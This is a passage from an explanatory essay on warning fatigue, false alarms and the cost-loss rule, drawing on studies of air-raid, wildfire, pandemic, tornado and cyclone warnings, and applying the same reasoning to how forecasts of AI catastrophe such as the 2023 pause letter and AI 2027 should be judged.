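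That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. They call the extra decline in the more exposed group marginal in their own discussion. If time under alert caused most of the fading, one might expect a wider gap between the groups. But even the less exposed half had lived through months of alerts by the summer, so a narrow gap doesn't rule out fatigue. People may also have grown used to the war itself, which would have dulled their response even with fewer alerts, and the data can't easily separate this effect from fatigue with the warnings.

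### What the fading cost

Van Dijcke and colleagues also estimated how many casualties the alerts had prevented. In the early months, there were fewer civilian casualties where people moved more after an alert. Applying that relationship to the whole period, they calculated that the response had prevented 1,617 casualties, equal to 45% of those recorded. If people would have taken some shelter even without alerts, the estimate falls to 1,269, or 35%.

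These percentages compare the casualties people avoided with those that occurred. The avoided casualties come to about 31% and 26% of everyone who would have been killed or injured without the response. If people had kept responding as strongly as they did at first, they could have avoided a further 8 to 15% of the recorded casualties, or roughly 290 to 540 people. These estimates all assume that the early link between movement and casualties was causal and still held in September.

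If these estimates are even roughly right, the alerts did far more good than was lost to fatigue. A government that issued fewer alerts to limit fatigue would need to be confident that the ones it dropped were nearly useless.

The response could also recover. Before several public holidays, including Victory Day and Independence Day, the government announced nationwide that it had credible intelligence about Russian attacks. The paper's detailed results show that local alerts on those days drew a response about 50% larger than similar alerts in the same months, though its introduction describes the response as nearly twice as large. People may have behaved differently because it was a holiday. But the effect came while the response was generally declining, which suggests that people could still react more strongly when the government gave them a particular reason to think an attack was likely.

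Within the same alert region, people 275 km further from the front line responded about half as strongly to alerts. An alert had the same meaning in both places, and Van Dijcke and colleagues argue that the chance of a bombing was also similar. They take the difference as a sign that people respond more when the danger feels close. People near the front may have been right to think they were in more danger, but their response also weakened in the last period.

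### Ukraine and Israel in later years

No comparable study of phone movements has been done in Ukraine since 2022, but reporters have described how people behave after four years of war. Reuters' *After narrow escape, air raid sirens spark panic for a Kyiv child* (2026) reports that some people rush to the nearest shelter when a siren sounds, while others ignore it out of fatigue. In bb.lv's *In Ukraine, mobile alerts are rarely used*, volunteer Anna-Maria Melnyk says her fear has dulled, although a missile that landed near her house killed a 12-year-old boy. She sends her family to the shelter but stays in the apartment herself, and sometimes she only draws the curtains.

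Melnyk evidently believes the danger is real, since she sends her family away from it. Normalcy bias, in the sense of thinking a disaster unlikely, doesn't describe her well. For others, a large part of the problem is that responding disrupts daily life. Nikita Holovchenko, who represents a journalists' organisation in Kyiv, told the same reporters that people in regions with frequent alerts could not work or live normally if they went to a shelter every time. Many of the drones and missiles that set off the alerts are only passing over on their way elsewhere.

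Ukrainians also still want protection. Dysa (2026), in *Shelter gaps leave Ukrainians desperate, angry as Russian attacks mount*, describes dozens of people in a heavily bombed district of Kyiv who gathered in July to press the authorities to open a bomb shelter. In late summer, Russia began to use jet-powered drones extensively. According to Meduza's *Russia’s air attacks are disrupting daily life across Ukraine* (2026), sirens now sound constantly in the big cities and people have had to adapt again. These reports cover individuals and districts, so they can't show what share of the population still takes shelter.

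People's feelings about repeated warnings may fade before their behaviour changes, so someone who feels calmer during an air-raid alarm may still go down to the basement. *Examining terror management theory in Ukraine* reports on a study that followed Ukrainians for four weeks in the winter of 2022–23 to see how air-raid alarms and explosions affected their mental health. The study found signs of habituation, though the effects were weak, and some people may have grown used to the war before it began.

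Most Israelis still respond to sirens after decades of rocket fire. In the Brookdale survey, conducted in late March 2026 during the war with Iran, 66% said they always went to a protected space when the sirens sounded, and another 16% said they usually did. More than half of those who did not always go cited motivation or risk, such as tiredness, not wanting to get up at night, or thinking a missile was unlikely to hit them. About a third mentioned physical obstacles. Nationally, 13% have no protected space, and people with a safe room in their apartment or on their floor were more likely to use it than people who had to go further.

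These answers describe a single week, so they can't show whether the response had fallen since the war began. People may also exaggerate how often they follow the rules. Around the same time, a security source told Ynet that his biggest fear was indifference, because Iran was firing a few missiles at a time in many waves, and each wave set off more sirens. He gave no figures to show that people had become indifferent.

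An older article on public attitudes, *Perception of the threat of War in Israel*, suggests that Israelis have come to see missiles as less of a personal risk, possibly because the Iron Dome defence system reassures them. In the Gaza conflicts of 2009, 2012 and 2014, civilians were killed or injured after disregarding instructions. If Iron Dome is the reason, people have too much confidence in the defences, and sounding fewer sirens would not change that.

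Israel has nevertheless tried to reduce the burden. It now divides the country into about 1,700 alert zones, and splits large cities between several of them, so that a missile heading for one district doesn't send millions of people to shelters. People get fewer alerts as a result, but those in danger are still warned.

### The Valparaíso wildfires

A study from Chile seems to show people tiring of alerts in less than a day. On February 2, 2024, wildfires broke out in the Valparaíso region and killed 137 people. *Use of mobile phone data to measure behavioral response* (Elejalde, Naushirvanov and colleagues, 2025) analysed anonymous records from about 580,000 phones on one network. The researchers counted the phones connected to each tower every 15 minutes and compared the counts with those from the same days of the previous week.

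The first evacuation alert went out at 4:45 p.m. Connections had already risen above normal, to an average of about 658 per tower, probably because people were looking for information and calling one another. Within an hour and a half they fell to about 132, which was 80% below the peak and roughly 70% below the usual level. They returned to normal around midnight. The authorities sent another alert at 10:45 the next morning, and connections did not visibly change.

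Elejalde and colleagues suggest that people had developed alert fatigue. Another possible explanation is that people had already left and couldn't leave again. But connections on the second day were 20 to 40% above normal, which suggests that most people had come back. Some of the phones may have belonged to rescue workers and journalists, though Elejalde and colleagues doubt that there were enough of them to account for the recovery. The count could also overstate how many people were in town, because if home internet was down, people who usually relied on Wi-Fi would have shown up on the mobile network.

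The fatigue explanation has bigger problems. The first alert applied to an area covered by only two of the more than 100 towers that the study eventually counts as warned. The next alert to name new areas came at 6:30 p.m., after connections had collapsed. So most of the people who left in the first hour and a half can't have been obeying an alert addressed to them. They may have seen the smoke or heard about the alert from someone else.

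Places that received no alert at all emptied as well. To compare towers of different sizes, Elejalde and colleagues used an index:

REX = (phones now − phones normally) / (phones now + phones normally)

The index equals 0 when the number of connected phones is normal and −1 when none are connected. In warned areas it fell to between −0.80 and −0.93, depending on the area's wealth. In areas without a warning, it fell to −0.81 in wealthy ones, where only about a tenth of the usual number of phones were still connected, and to −0.47 in poor ones, where a little over a third were.

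It is hard to believe that nine out of ten people in wealthy neighbourhoods outside the warned areas left within a couple of hours and were home by midnight. A power or phone network failure would produce much the same pattern. Elejalde and colleagues acknowledge that congestion and damaged equipment could have lowered the counts. They try to correct for this by comparing warned areas with unwarned ones, but the comparison only works if these problems affected both equally.

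The weak response on the second day is also hard to attribute to fatigue, because communities that received their first alert that day reacted weakly too. Wealthy areas did respond somewhat to the later alerts, with the index falling to −0.25. Elejalde and colleagues' statistical model explained 29 to 43% of the variation in movement on the first day but only about 3% on the second. This confirms that the alerts had little effect on movement on the second day, but it doesn't show why. People may have been tired of alerts, or they may have looked outside and judged that the worst was over.

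### Korea's pandemic alerts

South Korean authorities sent an average of 414 alerts a year between 2005 and 2019, and 54,402 a year during the pandemic, according to Daum's *Alert fatigue* (2023), an article from The Korea Herald. Until 2017 only one ministry could send alerts, and when an earthquake struck Gyeongju in 2016, its messages were nine minutes late. The government responded by letting provinces and cities, and later districts, send their own. The Korea Times (2023) reports more than 145,000 alerts about COVID-19 over three years, with a peak of 10,490 in December 2020.

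Frequent alerts continued after the pandemic. On a rainy day in July 2023, a woman in Seoul received 13 alerts from six different offices, and told the Herald that there were too many to read properly. Officials had a reason to keep sending them, since nobody could blame an office for a disaster it had warned about. Before the pandemic, when alerts were less frequent, sending more seems to have helped. The Herald describes University of Seoul research that found each additional alert between 2011 and 2019 reduced disaster recovery costs by about 100 million won.

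Pandemic alerts also had some effect on where people went. In *The Impact of Wireless Emergency Alerts on a Floating Population in Seoul*, Yoon, Lim and Park (2024) compared 6,442 alerts with the hourly number of people in each of the city's 25 districts from January 2020 to January 2021. After allowing for each district's usual pattern by hour and day of the week, they found that each alert was associated with a 1.3 to 1.4% drop in the number of people in the district. The association disappeared when they matched alerts to the wrong districts or times. Only alerts that named particular locations showed a clear effect.

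This is the best evidence that people can go on responding to frequent alerts, but it also shows a sign that the response faded. The drop was about twice as large in the first 82 days, a period Yoon and colleagues singled out because fewer people would have blocked the alerts by then. The 13-month average of 1.3% includes those early weeks, so the drop in the later months was probably smaller. People were also more frightened of the virus at the start, and an alert usually meant new cases nearby, which may have kept people away by themselves. Yoon and colleagues claim only a correlation, because they could not observe whether the people who received alerts moved to safer places.

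Yeon and colleagues likewise saw the effect of alerts weaken over 2020 in their study of Ulsan, which linked local warnings, but not general guidance, to less foot traffic. They attribute the weak result for guidance partly to repetition, since telling people to wear masks was essential at first but did less once everyone had heard it many times. The government came to a similar view and restricted messages about general precautions, as well as messages in the middle of the night.

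In a survey of 314 Korean office workers reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Disaster Alert Bomb*, 98.1% said the COVID-19 alerts were helpful, and 63.4% said they had felt tired of them. Many respondents must therefore have found the alerts both helpful and tiring. A poll that asked only about tiredness would make the alerts look like a failure.

Fatigue is also linked to whether people think they can do anything. *Korean and Chinese citizens’ pandemic fatigue and related factors* measured how weary people had become of the pandemic and of hearing about it. In both countries, people with a stronger sense of efficacy were less weary. That confidence may protect people from fatigue, or weariness may make precautions seem pointless. The result resembles the finding that fear appeals work best when people have something effective to do.

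### Switching alerts off

People who are tired of alerts can still respond to the next one if it looks serious, but they won't see it if they have switched alerts off. *The implication of frequency of the Korean Public Alert Service (KPAS)* (2022) reports on an online survey of 1,212 people. Those who thought alerts were more frequent also felt more distrust and fatigue, and people with these feelings were more inclined to block or avoid alerts. The survey asked about all of these at the same time, so irritated people may just have remembered more alerts.

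Nobody knows how many Koreans have blocked emergency alerts, because the government can't collect that information. This makes it hard for studies of fading to explain a drop in the average response. If the average falls by half, half the population may have blocked the alerts while the rest respond as before, or everyone may have become less responsive. A clearer message could help in the second case, but in the first it wouldn't reach the people who had blocked the alerts.

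In the invented flood town, 95% of people received the warning and 18% acted on it. If a fifth of those recipients had switched off their alerts beforehand, 76% would have received the warning and about 14% would have acted. A person who blocks alerts out of irritation with daily messages about masks may also miss one about a flood.

So many people in Ukraine switched off emergency notifications on their phones that the authorities gradually stopped sending loud phone alerts in most places, according to bb.lv. People turned to apps that let them choose the volume and type of alert, and to Telegram channels that describe each attack. Holovchenko muted his app because he saw no point in hearing about a few drones 100 km away, and he reads the Telegram messages with the sound off.

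This is partly a sensible adjustment, since he can learn what is coming and where from the channels but not from the siren. But he relies on being awake and looking at his phone, or on a large attack being loud enough to hear. If a missile arrived at 3 a.m. with little noise beforehand, he would still be asleep.

### Repetition and belief

Repeating a warning can make people pay less attention to it but also make them more likely to believe it. This increase in belief is called the illusory truth effect. In 1977, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to rate how likely 60 plausible statements were to be true, in three sessions two weeks apart. Twenty of the statements appeared every time, and the students' confidence in those rose from session to session, whether the statements were true or false. The usual explanation is that familiar sentences are easier to take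 in, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

In 2015, Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition increased belief even in statements that contradicted what participants knew, such as the claim that a sari is the pleated skirt worn by Scots. In a 2021 study, Aumyo Hassan and Sarah Barber repeated trivia statements up to 27 times. Belief kept rising, but the largest increase came the second time people saw a statement. These experiments used trivia, and participants did not have to act on their answers as people might have to act on a warning. They do suggest that the first few repetitions of a message produce most of the gain in belief.

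If repeating a warning makes people more likely to believe it, that helps most when doubt is what stops them from acting. Ukrainians in the summer of 2022 already knew that Russia was firing missiles at their cities, so more sirens could hardly have made the threat more credible. Repetition might do more to convince people of an unfamiliar danger that many of them doubt, at least at first.

Roy-Stang and Davies raise the effect in connection with news about AI. They add that people underestimate how much repetition affects them, which makes it hard to correct for. A reader who has seen fifty headlines about extinction may feel that she has weighed the evidence fifty times, even if every headline comes from the same interview.

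One remedy they discuss is reminding people to consider whether a claim is true. The psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that such a reminder made people better at judging accuracy. They also suggest that social media companies could count how often a user has seen similar messages and let her ask for fewer. Neither measure would by itself distinguish true warnings from false ones, and a user who asked for fewer messages about a real danger would be opting out of alerts much as people in Seoul and Kyiv did.

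## False alarms and when a warning is worth giving

The cry-wolf effect, unlike warning fatigue, happens only when earlier warnings were false. Forecasters who worry about it have a reason to wait until they are nearly sure, and by then the warning may come too late, as it did in Valencia.

Most of the research concerns tornado warnings in the United States, because so many of them are false. The false alarm ratio, the share of warnings during which no tornado touches down in the warned area, is about 75%. If false alarms make people unwilling to respond, the effect should show up there.

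### Whether people stop responding

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes in different parts of the country between 1986 and 2004. Tornadoes killed 12 to 29% more people and injured 14 to 32% more where the false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher. Simmons and Sutter controlled for the frequency and strength of the tornadoes and for how much advance warning people had. But they had no data on who took shelter, and regions with many false alarms may differ from others in ways the study did not control for.

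For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by phone about what they had done, within about a month of 17 storms or warnings between 2008 and 2010. Each additional percentage point in a county's false alarm ratio was associated with about 2% lower odds that someone there had taken any protective action. If 80% of people act in one county, about 77% would act in a county whose ratio is ten points higher. The odds of taking shelter, rather than doing nothing, were about 5% lower per point.

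Trainor and colleagues believed this was the first direct statistical evidence of a link between false alarms and behaviour, but they urged significant caution. Everyone in a county has the same false-alarm ratio, so they were in effect comparing only 17 counties. The events ranged from warnings with no tornado to very violent tornadoes, and their model did not account for that difference. Some people may have ignored a warning because the sky looked harmless, regardless of their county's record. The survey's response rate was also only 11%.

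Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in 12 southeastern states and found no such link. Neither the false alarm ratio in people's counties nor the number of warnings predicted whether they said they had acted on a warning. However, the ratios may have been too similar to reveal an effect. They averaged 87 to 88%, and about 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning over five years had been false. Comparing counties with false alarm ratios of 40% and 90% would be a better test.

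Findings conflict even more on how people respond to the number of false alarms they perceive. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) surveyed 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions. Those who thought the warning system inaccurate had less trust in the National Weather Service, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2021), in *Socio-meteorology*, cite a survey of 640 students in which the odds of sheltering fell by nearly 1% for each extra percentage point of perceived false alarms. In Lim and colleagues' surveys, however, the odds of acting rose by almost 1% per point, and Trainor and colleagues found no clear relationship.

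People who follow warnings closely may notice more of the false ones and also take shelter more often, which could explain the odd result in the Southeast. A survey can't easily separate this from the effect of the false alarms themselves.

In an experiment, researchers can decide who gets the false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had students play the manager of a road maintenance company. Each night they could spend $1,000 on salting the roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. Many of the students got advice from a computer program, and LeClerc and Joslyn varied how often its recommendations to salt were false alarms.

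The Society for Risk Analysis' *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) reports the main comparison, among 354 students. One group received 45 recommendations to salt roads, of which 29 (64%) were false alarms, and another received 56, of which 38 (68%) were. The students who received the nine extra false alarms trusted the forecasts less, followed the advice less and made worse decisions. LeClerc and Joslyn called the effect moderate. Reducing false alarms slightly below 64% did not significantly improve results, and students whose program rarely recommended salting also did worse. Telling students the probability of freezing improved compliance and decisions more than reducing false alarms did.

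Students playing for a small prize may behave differently from families in the path of a tornado. False alarms did more harm in the driving experiments in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026). A warning sound helped people spot a hazard about 0.4 seconds sooner, even when its timing was right only 80% of the time. When some of the sounds were false alarms, the warnings brought no benefit, but the two experiments also differed in how common hazards were, which may be part of the reason.

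The casualty figures and the salting experiment make it likely that false alarms do some harm. But no tornado study has found anything close to what happens in the fable, where the villagers stop coming altogether.

### How people count false alarms

People count fewer false alarms than forecasters do. Lim and colleagues' participants thought that about 39% of warnings in their area were false, less than half the true figure, and their guesses were unrelated to their own county's record. Of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed, 65% rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10, although in most of their areas more than half of warnings were false.

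They had little chance to learn the true figure. The Weather Service announces a warning through every available channel, but it has no routine way of telling people afterwards that the warning was false, or why. People also mean different things by "false alarm". About 41% of those interviewed described a reasonable warning of something that then did not happen, and 35% described a warning that nobody should have given. Another 7% thought of siren tests and malfunctions, and 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes. If a tornado touches down ten miles away, the forecaster may count the warning as correct while someone who saw only rain counts it as false.

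Trainor and colleagues found that people who trusted their local forecasters thought false alarms were rarer. People don't necessarily resent false alarms. Lim and colleagues' participants reported much more relief and gratitude when a tornado failed to appear, and no more anger. About 58% said a false alarm made them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, while 44% said it made them more critical of future warnings, so some evidently agreed with both statements.

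People can also feel that there have been many false alarms when there have been few. *VigiFlood* (Adam, 2020) describes the floods that killed 15 people in the Aude department of southern France in October 2018. Forecasters first issued an orange warning, the second-highest level, and raised it to red only after several towns had flooded. An Interior Ministry spokesman said orange warnings were used so often that people no longer took them into account. But Aude had received only three orange warnings for rain and floods that year before the disaster. The most recent, a few days earlier, should have made people more careful, because that rain had probably soaked the ground.

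Even a correct warning can affect people like a false alarm if they come to no harm. According to *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* (2026), Californians whose homes were not seriously damaged in the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake tended to assume that the aftershocks would be harmless too. People usually draw the same lesson from a false alarm.

This partly explains how Trainor and colleagues could find that behaviour was linked to the actual ratio but not the perceived one. People may come to distrust a smoke detector without remembering how often it has gone off. The link with the actual ratio may instead have been a coincidence in the 17 counties studied. Either way, officials can't use their own records alone to work out how much trust they have lost. The UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) advises agencies to be open with the public, which can reduce scepticism about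 the warning and whoever issued it.

### The cost-loss rule

Reducing false alarms usually means missing more real events. After a tornado killed more than 150 people in Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, the Weather Service concluded that frequent sirens had made many residents complacent, and it set out to reduce false alarms. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (2017), the false alarm ratio fell from 73% in 2011 to 70% in 2015, and forecasters detected fewer storms over the same period.

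How many false alarms are worth accepting depends on what they cost and what a missed event costs. Suppose that protecting oneself costs C, whether or not the disaster comes, and that it prevents a loss of L if the disaster does come. If the probability of the disaster is p, someone who does nothing can expect to lose p × L on average. Acting is worthwhile when this is more than the cost:

p × L > C, or p > C/L

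If acting on a warning costs $1 and prevents a loss of $50 when the warning is true, acting is worthwhile when the warning has more than a 2% chance of being true. At exactly 2%, people who act on 50 warnings spend $50 and save $50 on average, so they break even although 49 of the warnings are false. At 10%, nine out of ten warnings are still false, but acting on 50 of them costs $50 and saves $250 on average.

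The rule explains why a high false alarm ratio doesn't show that a forecaster is bad. In the salting game, the threshold was $1,000/$5,000, or 20%, and the program that followed the rule exactly had 64% false alarms. The threshold also depends on how much loss the action prevents. If sheltering prevents only half the loss, L falls to 25 and the threshold doubles to 4%.

The cost of acting is also significant. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion a year. Those warnings covered whole counties. Warning a smaller area lowers C, so forecasters can justify a warning when a tornado is less likely.

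Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, applied the same reasoning to volcanoes. In their calculation for Whakaari in New Zealand, a false alarm costs $0.5 million and a missed eruption has a 20% chance of causing a $20 million catastrophe. A missed eruption therefore costs $4 million on average, as much as eight false alarms. They also studied the 2014 eruption of Ontake in Japan, which came with little warning and killed 63 people. A computer forecast could have avoided about 90% of the losses there, but with 40 false alarms. Closing a hiking trail does little harm compared with the deaths it can prevent. However, the estimate is based on a single eruption and assumes that hikers would still have obeyed a closure after 40 false alarms.

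Earthquake warnings would still include false alarms and misses even if the system had perfect knowledge of the source. In *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) simulated a system that knows an earthquake's size and location the moment it begins. The shaking at any one spot still varies by a factor of about two. When the system alerted people only if it expected very strong shaking, it missed 63% of the cases that mattered, and only 25% were correct alerts. Minson and colleagues conclude that people who can tolerate false alerts, such as someone who only has to get under a table, do best to be alerted at much weaker expected shaking, because they lose very little when an alert is false.

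### What lost trust adds to the cost

The simple rule leaves out how one warning affects people's response to the next. If false alarms reduce the response to later warnings, the forecaster should count that as part of the harm they do.

In a hypothetical town, 80% of people respond to a warning, and each false alarm reduces that share by a fixed fraction. If the fraction is 2%, about 65% (80% × 0.98¹⁰) still respond after ten false alarms, so warnings remain largely effective. If it is 20%, only about 9% (80% × 0.80¹⁰) respond, and a warning of a real disaster would make little difference.

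This also raises the threshold for warning. Suppose the costs are the same as before and one more disaster is certain to come before trust recovers. A false alarm then wastes the town's effort now and reduces its protection later. If each false alarm reduces response by 2%, the probability at which a warning becomes worthwhile rises from 2% to about 4%. If the loss is 20%, it rises to about 18%. So whether the forecaster should warn at 10% depends on how quickly trust decays, which the tornado studies disagree about. The difference between the 80% and 77% implied by Trainor and colleagues' result is much closer to the 2% loss, though it comes from comparing different counties, not from following one town over time.

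Sawada and colleagues built a similar effect into a computer model of floods, which they ran for 1,000 simulated years. In one stretch, the public lost much of its trust after a run of false alarms, and a correctly predicted severe flood 12 years later did more damage than it would have otherwise. This loss, which Sawada and colleagues call an "implicit cost", made a higher warning threshold worthwhile even when acting on a warning cost nothing. Trust mattered most in well-protected societies with rare floods, where people have few memories of past disasters and forecasters have few chances to prove themselves right. The model assumes the cry-wolf effect, so it shows what the effect would lead to but isn't evidence that the effect exists.

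A better detector can help more than a stricter threshold. In *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019), an authority decides whether to order an evacuation after a signal that may be wrong, and the people in the building decide whether to obey. Suppose there is a real threat 1% of the time. If the detector is right 90% of the time, an alarm means only an 8% chance of a real threat, because the detector can go wrong on so many safe days. At 99% accuracy, the chance rises to 50%.

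Someone who finds leaving worthwhile only when the chance of danger is above 10% would sensibly ignore the first alarm and obey the second. An observer might attribute her staying to normalcy bias, when she has applied the cost-loss rule to a poor detector. Rigos and colleagues also recommend announcing drills in advance, so that people don't mistake them for alarms.

### What a quiet decade says about an AI warning

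The same arithmetic applies to warnings about catastrophic AI risk, except that nobody has a record of past cases from which to estimate the probability. Suppose a warner puts the chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years at 10%, and a sceptic puts it at 1%. If a precaution is worth taking only when the chance is above 2%, they will disagree about whether to take it. If the precaution is less burdensome, so that it is worth taking at any chance above 0.5%, both should want it, even if they still disagree about the probability.

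A quiet decade would be only weak evidence against the warner, though many people will say that the warner was wrong. The warner had given a quiet decade a 90% chance, and the sceptic had given it 99%, so the odds in the warner's favour should be multiplied by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely to be right would now give the warner a 48% chance instead of 50%.

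A more confident warner would do much worse. If she had said 90%, she would have given only a 10% chance to what actually happened. Her odds of being right would be multiplied by 0.10/0.99, or about 0.10, and her chance of being right would fall from 50% to about 9%. The warner who said 10% would fall that far only after roughly 24 quiet decades.

Confident warnings may attract more attention, but they damage the warner's credibility when they turn out to be wrong. They may also discredit more careful warners. Newspapers often leave out the probability a warner gave, and a reader who remembers only that "experts" said AI would kill everyone may hold one group's failed prediction against all of them, whatever the others actually predicted.

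### GPT-2, the pause letter and AI 2027

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue text in fluent English, but released only a much smaller version. The company said that people could misuse the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

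OpenAI had warned of what people might do with a model like GPT-2, without giving a probability or a date. Nine months without clear signs of misuse therefore couldn't refute the warning, though critics accused OpenAI of hype and people who doubt AI warnings still bring up GPT-2 as the model that was supposedly too dangerous to release. Without a probability or a date, the warning also deserves little credit as a forecast, even though misuse of this kind did come later with far more capable models. In 2024 OpenAI reported that covert influence campaigns linked to Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its products to write posts and comments. GPT-2 itself was probably too weak to do much harm. Under the cost-loss rule, delaying its release could still have been reasonable, since the delay set researchers back only a few months and OpenAI did not know how people would use the model.

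In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it. No general pause followed, and no catastrophe occurred in the next six months.

However, the six months were the length of the proposed pause. The letter didn't predict when a disaster would happen, so a reader can reject its advice but can't fairly say that its prediction failed. It asked whether society should risk losing control of its civilisation, and argued that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the risks were manageable. Its most testable statements were about the present. It said that AI systems were becoming competitive with people at general tasks, which has held up very well,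 and that laboratories were racing to build systems that even their creators could not reliably control.

*AI 2027* is easier to test. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published this month-by-month scenario in April 2025. In it, AI surpasses the best human programmers in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent, far exceeding human ability in general, by about the end of that year. The scenario then splits into one ending in which AI kills almost everyone in 2030 and another in which developers slow down and people survive. The authors presented 2027 as plausible, though their central estimates were mostly later.

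They moved those estimates even later over the following months, and some commentators took this as a sign that the alarm had been false. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its estimates earlier. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the authors said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. Previously, the author who expected it soonest had put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50%.

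Nobody can yet call *AI 2027* a false alarm, because its main dates haven't passed. The November 2026 revision doesn't prove it right either, since it is a new forecast by the same people, though they had new evidence for it. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If that doesn't happen, and a sceptic had put the chance at 5%, the odds favouring them over the sceptic should be multiplied by between 0.37 and 0.68. That would damage their credibility, but much less than the title might suggest to someone who remembers only the year. It would also count against their view of how fast AI improves, which is a separate question from whether very capable AI would be dangerous.

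### Y2K and the preparedness paradox

If people heed a warning and prevent the disaster, the warning can look false. This is known as the preparedness paradox, and the usual example is the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K. To save memory, many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year. Engineers warned that on January 1, 2000, these programs would read "00" as 1900 and miscalculate or stop working. Governments and companies worldwide spent several hundred billion dollars checking and repairing them.

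Very little went wrong that night. That was likely whether or not the warning was true, but many people decided it had been a hoax or an overreaction. Suppose the chance of serious disruption was 90% without repairs, and the repairs removed 95% of that risk. That leaves a 4.5% chance of disruption, so someone who fully believed the warning should have put the chance of a quiet night at 95.5%. Someone who thought the danger was imaginary would have put it at nearly 100%. The quiet night should therefore lower the odds that the warning was true by less than 5%.

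Tests and later failures are better evidence about the Y2K fault than the quiet New Year's night, and they show that it was real and could hurt people. When engineers set the clocks forward on unrepaired systems, some failed. Repairs also missed a few faults. One caused a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women and give more than 150 of them the wrong result for their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

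Sceptics of the Y2K warnings reasonably point out that some countries, including Italy, started preparing late and spent far less, yet also had few problems. This suggests that some of the money spent elsewhere was wasted, and that engineers could have repaired many of the minor faults after they appeared. It doesn't show that all the money was wasted, because those countries relied less on computers and used software that companies elsewhere had already fixed. The warnings were probably right about the fault, but the more sensational ones probably exaggerated how much of modern life would collapse.

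Warnings about AI could run into the same difficulty. If developers add safeguards because of a warning and no catastrophe follows, people may conclude that the safeguards were unnecessary. But the paradox is also a convenient excuse for a failed prediction. Someone who gave a warning can honestly use it only if the precautions were taken and there is independent reason to think they worked. The laboratories did not pause in 2023, so the letter's signatories cannot claim that a pause prevented a catastrophe in the six months that followed.

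## What preparation adds before a warning comes

The engineers who repaired the Y2K fault knew years ahead which night it would take effect. Few disasters have a known date, so Omer and Alon's first stage begins with officials publicly admitting that one could happen.

An admission of this kind should make a later warning easier to believe. Someone who has heard for years that the river can reach her street doesn't have to take in the idea for the first time at 3 a.m. People who have prepared also know what a warning means, so they go uphill when they hear a long siren tone instead of going to the window. A family that has already agreed to walk to the school on the hill doesn't have to compare its options under stress, and probably has a stronger sense of efficacy too. Practice may help most against the kind of freezing Leach describes.

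Preparation can also improve the final step, which better wording hardly affects. In the invented flood town, if 90% of convinced people were able to act instead of 70%, the share of people who protect themselves would rise from 18% to 23% with the same warning.

### Bangladesh's cyclones

In November 1970 a cyclone drove the sea over the low islands of what is now Bangladesh and killed about 500,000 people, though that figure is very rough. *Building Resilience from the Grassroots* (Haque, Haider and colleagues, 2022) puts the toll above a million. But by every count, cyclone deaths there have fallen enormously since then.

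| Cyclone | Deaths | What the country had by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | about 500,000 | 132 council buildings with an upper floor for shelter, no volunteer programme |
| 1991 | almost 140,000 | a volunteer programme, warnings that reached about 60% of people, shelters of which only two in five were usable |
| 2007 (Sidr) | about 3,400 to 4,200 | 42,675 volunteers, warnings that reached 78% of people, some 1,500 to 2,400 shelters |
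| 2024 (Remal) | at least 16 | about 76,000 volunteers, warnings by mobile phone, 9,424 shelters in use |

The volunteers belong to the Cyclone Preparedness Programme, which the government and the Red Crescent set up after the 1970 disaster. Each village unit now has ten men and ten women. When a cyclone approaches, they go round with megaphones and hand sirens, then help frail, disabled and pregnant neighbours to reach a shelter.

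Warnings probably explain little of the fall in deaths between the 1991 cyclone and Sidr, because the share of people who left home barely changed. Paul (2008), in *Hazard Warnings and Compliance with Evacuation Orders*, surveyed 257 households three months after Sidr and found that some 33% had left, compared with 30.5% in a survey after the 1991 cyclone. If nothing else had changed and those who stayed had died at the same rate as in 1991, deaths would have fallen by about 4%, or by about 14% using the government's higher estimate that 40% left before Sidr. Deaths actually fell by about 97%. The two surveys covered different stretches of coast, and neither could include households that had lost everyone, but errors of that kind could hardly account for such a large difference.

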